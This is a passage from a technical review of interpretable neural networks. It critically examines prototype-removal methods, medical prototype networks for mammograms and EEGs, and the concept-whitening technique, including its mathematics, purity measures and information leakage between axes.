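Restricting each prototype to its own class keeps the matrix *H* small. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes, an unrestricted last layer has 400,000 weights, and *H* would take up about 640 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. With one weight per prototype, *H* takes up 16 megabytes. Donnelly and colleagues give 5.12 terabytes and 128 megabytes, apparently because they counted bits. Across three datasets and six backbones, computing the set took less than 20 minutes once the first network was trained, and each removal took at most a few seconds.

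The method guarantees that the loss on the training images stays below the limit, but only as far as the approximation holds. It does not guarantee accuracy on new images, which Donnelly and colleagues measured separately. In their tests, accuracy held up even after they removed as many as 100 randomly chosen prototypes.

To test the method with people, they added squares to the training photographs of 100 bird species, using a different colour for each species, and trained a network that learned to rely on the squares. Then 31 online participants looked through its prototypes and removed those that focused on the squares. They removed 80.8 prototypes on average and took 33.6 minutes in all, mostly looking at pictures. Donnelly and colleagues then tested other methods on the same removals. The table shows average computing time and the change in accuracy on photographs without squares, with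 standard deviations.

| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |
| Retraining the last layer with a penalty | 8.4 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| Setting the weights to zero | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |

ProtoPDebug had the best average, but its results varied so widely that some users would have received a much worse network. Retraining only the last layer came close to Proto-RSet and took just six minutes longer. But the retraining penalty does not force the unwanted weights to zero, so rejected prototypes can still influence decisions.

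The participants' choices are less impressive than the computing times. Donnelly and colleagues inspected the network's 1,509 prototypes and found only 27 that were clearly focused on squares, so the average participant removed about three times as many as necessary. The results describe the more careful users, because the researchers rejected the work of another 20 people who finished the task but found too few of the 27 or removed more than two prototypes from photographs without squares.

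A second test used photographs of skin lesions in seven categories, some of them cancerous. The network had 21 distinct prototypes. Donnelly and colleagues identified ten that either focused on areas outside the lesion or duplicated another prototype, and they removed nine. This left 12 prototypes and raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. For the tenth, the software warned that removing it would leave no acceptable model. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%.

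The warning was clearly right about accuracy, but it leaves a doctor with an awkward choice because the network depends on a prototype that seems unrelated to the lesion. Choosing new weights for the last layer cannot change that. If the fault lies in the backbone or the training images, someone still has to train a new network.

### Tests on medical data

Few researchers in medical imaging have tested whether prototype explanations are faithful. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, found 486 studies that use prototypes in medical imaging and analysed 101 of them in depth. Only 26 of the 101 offer explanations based on image parts or earlier cases, and only four of those 26 test whether the explanations are faithful.

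Rudin's lab built its best-known medical prototype network for mammograms, X-ray images of the breast. When Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021, *IAIA-BL*) first applied ProtoPNet to these images, its accuracy was high, but it relied on regions that had nothing to do with the disease. Their new network, IAIA-BL, follows a radiologist's steps more closely. It first compares a mass with prototypes of three types of margin: circumscribed (clear), indistinct (blurred) and spiculated (spiked). It then estimates the chance of cancer from the three margin scores. A spiculated margin raises the estimate most, and a circumscribed one lowers it.

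The dataset had 1,136 images from 484 patients at Duke. On 30 of these images, a radiologist marked exactly where the mass's margin showed. Training penalises a prototype for responding outside the marked area, or for responding at all to a mass with another type of margin. Detailed markings take a lot of work, but a few can usefully guide training on a much larger set of images with ordinary labels. Barnett and colleagues also replaced the single best match with an average over several of the best matches, which improved performance considerably.

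In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) tested the finished network on images from Emory University and from iCAD, a company that sells cancer-detection software. They compared it with VGG-16, a black-box model. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. They also measured activation precision, the share of a model's strongest responses that fall inside the box a radiologist drew around the mass.

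| | Duke | Emory | iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test images (patients) | 78 (49) | 103 (58) | 425 (207) |
| Margin AUC, IAIA-BL | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Margin AUC, VGG-16 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Cancer AUC, IAIA-BL | 0.84 | 0.74 | – |
| Cancer AUC, VGG-16 | 0.88 | 0.80 | – |
| Activation precision, IAIA-BL | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Activation precision, ProtoPNet | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.55 |

The table leaves out the cancer AUC for iCAD because only two of its 449 masses were benign. The fall in cancer AUC at Emory is uncertain, since the samples are small and the confidence intervals overlap. Margin AUC fell much more, though some of that fall may come from differences in labelling. One radiologist labelled all the Duke images, while several labelled the others, and radiologists often disagree about margins.

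Moffett and colleagues are too generous in concluding that the model's interpretability carried over to the new sites even though its performance did not. Activation precision shows that the network's activations fell on the mass, which is an improvement on ProtoPNet, though the looser boxes at Emory made a high score easier to reach. It doesn't show that the network classified the mass correctly. At Emory, IAIA-BL's AUC for indistinct margins was 0.50, no better than chance, so a radiologist who read "indistinct margin" as the reason for a prediction would have learned nothing from it.

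The black box, VGG-16, was also more useful at Emory. Moffett and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it missed fewer than 20% of the cancers at Duke. With those thresholds, both models flagged 26 of the 27 images with cancer at Emory, but IAIA-BL flagged 65 of the 76 benign images, while VGG-16 flagged 43.

Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022) tested whether such a model helps the people who use it, which the work above does not show. Their study, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, published in NEJM AI in 2024, used electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Doctors in intensive care use EEGs to find seizures and related patterns that can harm the brain, but the patterns have no sharp boundaries between them and even experts often disagree.

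The network learned from recordings of 2,711 patients at one hospital. It compares a whole 50-second recording, rather than part of one, with recordings of typical cases. Some of its prototypes represent two classes at once, for patterns that lie between them. It distinguished the six classes better than the black box it was based on. On 1,500 recordings from 327 patients at a second hospital, its average AUC fell only from 0.91 to 0.85, so its performance held up better at a new hospital than the mammography model's did.

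Eight medical workers, none of them an EEG expert, classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart. Half of the workers, chosen at random, had the network's help the first time, and the others had it the second time. With help, they saw the network's probability for each class and a similar prototype recording. Their average accuracy rose from 47% to 71%, and all eight improved. They agreed with one another in 62% of cases instead of 47%, and took 32 seconds per recording instead of 25.

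This is a large gain, but it may have little to do with interpretability. No group saw the probabilities without the prototypes, so the participants might have done just as well copying the answers of an accurate black box. Barnett and colleagues also chose recordings on which experts largely agreed, which makes the task easier than real work in intensive care. The EEG and mammography studies all used stored recordings or images and did not measure patient outcomes, so there is no evidence yet that these networks benefit patients.

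## Aligning a network layer with named concepts

Concept whitening starts with named concepts, unlike ProtoPNet, whose prototypes have no names. An engineer chooses the concepts, such as "airplane" or "bed", and training gives each one its own axis in a layer of the network.

Ordinary training rewards only correct classification, so information about beds can end up spread over many units. Researchers therefore often look for a direction in latent space, which combines many units. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method, TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors". To find the vector for stripes, for example, an analyst trains a linear classifier on the layer's features to tell photographs of striped objects from random photographs. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.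 If the score for "zebra" rises when the features move a little way along this vector, stripes count in favour of "zebra".

TCAV is a post-hoc explanation, so it depends on how the trained network arranges its latent space. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) describes two arrangements that cause problems. If all the features lie far from the origin, any two concepts lie in nearly the same direction from it. Centring the features solves this, but they may still form a long, narrow cloud, and unrelated concepts near the same end of it then lie in almost the same direction. This objection is weaker against TCAV than against methods that use the direction from the origin to a concept's examples, because a linear classifier can tilt its boundary to allow for the shape of the cloud.

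### Whitening and rotation

The engineer first collects example images for each concept. They can come from a separate dataset, and the main training images need no concept labels. The concept whitening module then replaces one of the network's batch-normalization layers, which give every feature zero mean and unit variance but leave the features correlated. The new module also removes the correlations. For a feature vector *z*, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, its output is

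$$\hat z=Q^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(z-\mu).$$

Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) whitens the features. They stay white under any rotation, which leaves the engineer free to choose the rotation *Q* that best lines up the axes with the concepts. The columns *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on of *Q* are the axes. If *m*ⱼ is the average whitened feature vector of the examples of concept *j*, the aim is

$$\max_Q\ \sum_{j=1}^{k} q_j\cdot m_j\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad Q^{T}Q=I.$$

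The constraint keeps the axes at right angles and of length 1.

In an image network, an image produces a map of values for each axis, with one value at each grid position. Chen and colleagues reduce each map to one number, the activation, by taking the maximum in each small neighbourhood and averaging these maxima.

Training alternates between two tasks. Ordinary training adjusts the network on the main images while the rotation *Q* stays fixed. After every 20 batches, the rest of the network stays fixed while batches of concept examples are used to update *Q* by one step. If the network is already trained, one more epoch, or pass through the training data, is usually enough.

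### A two-dimensional example

Suppose that a layer has two features with zero mean and this covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1/2}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.79&-0.21\\-0.21&0.79\end{pmatrix}.$$

The "bed" examples average (2, 1) and the "lamp" examples average (1, 2). The angle between these averages is 37 degrees (cosine 0.8). Whitening moves them to about (1.37, 0.37) and (0.37, 1.37), which increases the angle to 60 degrees (cosine 0.5).

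If both axes turn by an angle θ, the sum in the rotation problem is 2.73 cos θ. This is largest when θ is zero, so the best rotation is the identity, which leaves the axes in place. The average bed now scores 1.37 on the bed axis but still 0.37 on the lamp axis, so the concepts are not at right angles even though their axes are. Whitening removes correlations across all images, which does not guarantee that two particular concepts will be fully separate.

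### Is the rotation hard to find?

Chen and colleagues call an exact solution for the rotation intractable, because problems with a linear objective and quadratic constraints are NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody knows a fast method for all of them. But the problem they write down is an easy special case, the orthogonal Procrustes problem. To solve it, put the concept averages side by side as the columns of a matrix *M* and compute its singular value decomposition,

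$$M=USV^{T},$$

where *U* and *V* have perpendicular columns of length 1, and *S* is diagonal with no negative entries. The best concept axes are the columns of *UV*ᵀ. No choice of axes can make the sum larger than the total of the entries in *S*, and this choice reaches that total. In the example, the entries are 1.73 and 1, which add up to the same 2.73.

However, the experiments use the pooled activations, which are not linear. When an axis turns, the maximum can come from a different grid position, so the decomposition no longer gives the exact answer and a gradual search is reasonable. The exact solution would still apply with a plain average of each map, which Chen and colleagues also tried.

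### Accuracy and purity

The main experiments used Places365, a dataset of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The concept examples were objects cropped from MS COCO, a dataset that labels 80 kinds of object. Each run used three randomly chosen concepts and one extra epoch of training. The figures are the percentage of images classified correctly, averaged over five runs and over different positions of the module.

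| Network | Original | With concept whitening |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 53.6 | 53.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| DenseNet-161 | 55.3 | 55.5 |

The accuracy of all four networks stayed within one percentage point of the original. Raising the number of concepts from three to nine lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by less than half a point. This is not very surprising, because whitening and rotation are reversible, so the module loses no information, and the later layers can adapt to the new axes.

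To measure how well the layer separates concepts, Chen and colleagues divided the average cosine similarity between images of different concepts by the average similarity within concepts. A ratio of 1 means no separation. In a late layer of ResNet-18, the ratio averaged 0.94 in the standard network and 0.35 with concept whitening. In a third network, with an extra loss term for classifying the concepts, the ratio fell only to 0.85, so a network can learn to recognise concepts without giving them separate directions.

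Before division, the average cosine similarity between images of different concepts was 0.74 in the standard network and 0.05 after whitening. The ratio of 0.35 therefore implies that two images of the same concept had a cosine of only about 0.14 after whitening. Even two photographs of beds were nearly at right angles in the full latent space, where most of the 512 axes represent other things.

Concept purity is the AUC for distinguishing a concept's test images from images of the other 79 concepts by their activation on that concept's axis alone. In one ResNet-18 test, purity rose from 0.82 at the second layer to 0.99 at the sixteenth for "airplane", from 0.69 to 0.91 for "bed", and from 0.76 to 0.97 for "person". Across 14 concepts, the axes were generally purer than both TCAV's vectors and the best single units of a standard network.

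The comparison may be unfair to TCAV, though. Its classifiers were trained to tell cropped objects from whole Places365 scenes, but tested on telling one kind of cropped object from another. A classifier could do well in training by recognising that an image was cropped, whatever object it showed.

### Reading the axes

An engineer can see what an axis responds to by looking at the images with the highest activations on it. When the module replaced the second layer, the top images for "airplane" showed white or grey objects on blue backgrounds, and those for "bed" had warm colours. By the sixteenth layer, the top images showed actual airplanes and beds. A photograph of a blue bed ranked higher on the airplane axis than on the bed axis in early layers, but lower in later ones.

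These early-layer patterns depend partly on how the engineer computes the activation. When Chen and colleagues used the maximum of each map instead of their usual pooling, the early "bed" axis seemed to respond to boundaries between colours, so warm colours are not the only early-layer pattern associated with "bed".

Concept importance measures whether the network uses an axis. The engineer shuffles the values on axis *j* among the test images and divides the new loss by the original one:

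$$CI_j=\frac{\text{loss after shuffling axis } j}{\text{original loss}}.$$

A value near 1 means the network does about as well without the axis. For example, the "airplane" axis mattered for recognising airfields but not bedrooms. The network may still use a concept whose value is near 1, because other axes may carry the same information.

Chen and colleagues also tested the method on recognising malignant lesions in 9,058 images of skin lesions. Accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 72.3% with concept whitening and 71.7% without it. They chose two concepts, a patient under 20 and a lesion at least 10 millimetres across, because the dataset already recorded both. Age had an importance of about 1, while size was more important than roughly three quarters of the 512 axes.

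The most important axis had no name. Its top images suggested that it responds to the borders of lesions, which doctors also consider important. Chen and colleagues proposed that a physician label irregular borders so that they could become a named concept. This is a useful way to find a missing concept, but their reading of the axis is a guess based on a few images.

Rudin and colleagues point out that naming every axis in a layer with 500 units would require examples of 500 concepts, and that loading all those examples during training would take a long time. A continuous quantity such as age also needs a cut-off before it can serve as a concept.

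### Information leaks between axes

An axis can pass the purity test and still carry information about other concepts. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), using handwritten digits from 1 to 6. Their network classified each digit by whether it was less than 4. They aligned one axis of a layer with "is 1" and another with "is 2", and left the layer's other six axes unnamed.

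They then trained a second network to recognise the digits 1, 2 and 3 from the full map of a single axis. It identified any of the three with over 95% accuracy from any axis, whereas always answering "no" would be right about 83% of the time. Each axis therefore carried information about all three digits, even though the layer had passed the purity checks that Chen and colleagues used.

The leak has two causes. First, the purity test uses only one number per axis, while later layers can use the whole map, including where in the image the values are high. Second, whitening removes only linear relationships. For example, a number equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1 has no correlation with its own square but determines it completely.

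Mahinpei and colleagues also found that the final layer's weight was 0.874 for the "is 1" axis and 0.056 for the "is 2" axis, though both digits matter equally for the task. Someone reading these weights would wrongly conclude that the network barely uses the 2. The leak through the full maps cannot directly explain the difference, because this network's final layer received only one average per axis. The six unnamed axes may have supplied the missing information. Either way, a pure axis doesn't show that a decision uses only the concept on its label.

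This was one selected run of a very small network. In most runs, only one of the two named axes reached a high AUC. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, provide broader evidence from simple artificial datasets. For *k* concepts, their oracle impurity score is

$$\text{OIS}=\frac{2}{k}\,\|\pi(\hat c)-\pi(c)\|_F.$$

The entry of π(ĉ) in row *i* and column *j* is the AUC with which a small network predicts concept *j* from the learned representation of concept *i*. The matrix π(*c*) contains the AUCs for the same predictions made from the true labels, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two matrices' entries. The score is 0 if each representation predicts the other concepts exactly as well as its own label does, so it does not penalise concepts for naturally occurring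 together.

Full maps were less pure than pooled activations, which supports the explanation by Mahinpei and colleagues. Even with pooled activations, concept whitening was at least as impure as methods that learn without concept labels. Concept bottleneck models, which first predict the named concepts and then classify the image from those predictions alone, produced the purest representations. These results are the strongest evidence against the claim that concept whitening produces pure representations, although the datasets were much simpler than photographs of real scenes.

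Researchers disagree about how much such leaks matter. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, treat leakage as a fault and measure separately how much information leaks between concepts and how much leaks from concepts to the final task. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that the evidence of harm is often inconclusive. If the list of concepts is incomplete, a model often needs extra information to be accurate.

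That defence fits bottleneck models better than concept whitening, which has hundreds of unnamed axes to hold the extra information. But extra capacity doesn't necessarily prevent leakage. When Mahinpei and colleagues gave a bottleneck model a spare unit for a missing concept, the unit did not reliably learn the concept, and the named units still leaked information.

### Concepts that occur together

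Airplanes and sky often appear in the same photograph, so accurate detectors for them would be correlated. Whitening forbids this, and at least one of the two axes must therefore depart from its concept. Chen and colleagues suggest grouping related concepts into blocks and removing correlations only between blocks. With two blocks of two axes each, the covariance matrix after the transformation would be

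$$\begin{pmatrix}1&r&0&0\\r&1&0&0\\0&0&1&s\\0&0&s&1\end{pmatrix},$$

where *r* and *s* are the correlations allowed within the blocks. "Airplane" and "sky" could share the first block. They left this idea for future work.

*Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) arranges 21 agricultural concepts in a tree, with Fuji and Melrose apples under "apple". Its rotation step is also optimized so that a parent concept's examples score high on its children's axes, and an extra loss term keeps sibling concepts closer together than cousins.

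In their tests, ordinary concept whitening confused similar classes. Almost all images clustered together in the plane of the Melrose and Fuji axes, and the top five images for "Melrose apple" in an early layer were weeds. The tree version separated the apples better. Ordinary concept whitening does not always confuse similar classes, since Chen and colleagues had found that their axes could separate buses from cars. Accuracy with ResNet-50 was 69.5% for the tree version and about 69.3% for the ordinary one, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. The evidence that the tree version is easier to read comes mostly from pictures of selected concepts.

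In *Explainable AI in drug discovery*, Proietti, Ragno and colleagues (2023) applied concept whitening to networks that represent molecules as atoms joined by bonds. Their concepts included having fewer than five nitrogen and oxygen atoms. One epoch of further training gave very poor results, so they allowed up to 50. The best AUC rose from 0.89 to 0.97 for predicting whether a molecule enters the brain, and stayed at 0.80 for predicting whether it inhibits HIV. These figures are favorable to the method because they come from the best of five ways to compute activations. With the worst, the HIV result fell to 0.74.

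The count of nitrogen and oxygen atoms and the count of all atoms other than carbon and hydrogen are related concepts, and they remained similar after whitening. As in the two-dimensional example, two concepts can have perpendicular axes without their examples being perpendicular.

Researchers also apply the same whitening mathematics to the features of language models after training. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested whether concept vectors computed from whitened features show that one mathematical concept is a special case of another. In two language models, the vectors for a concept and its parent were nearly perpendicular (cosine roughly 0.1), much like those for unrelated concepts. Whitening may not explain this result, since vectors computed in another way also failed to show which concept contained the other.
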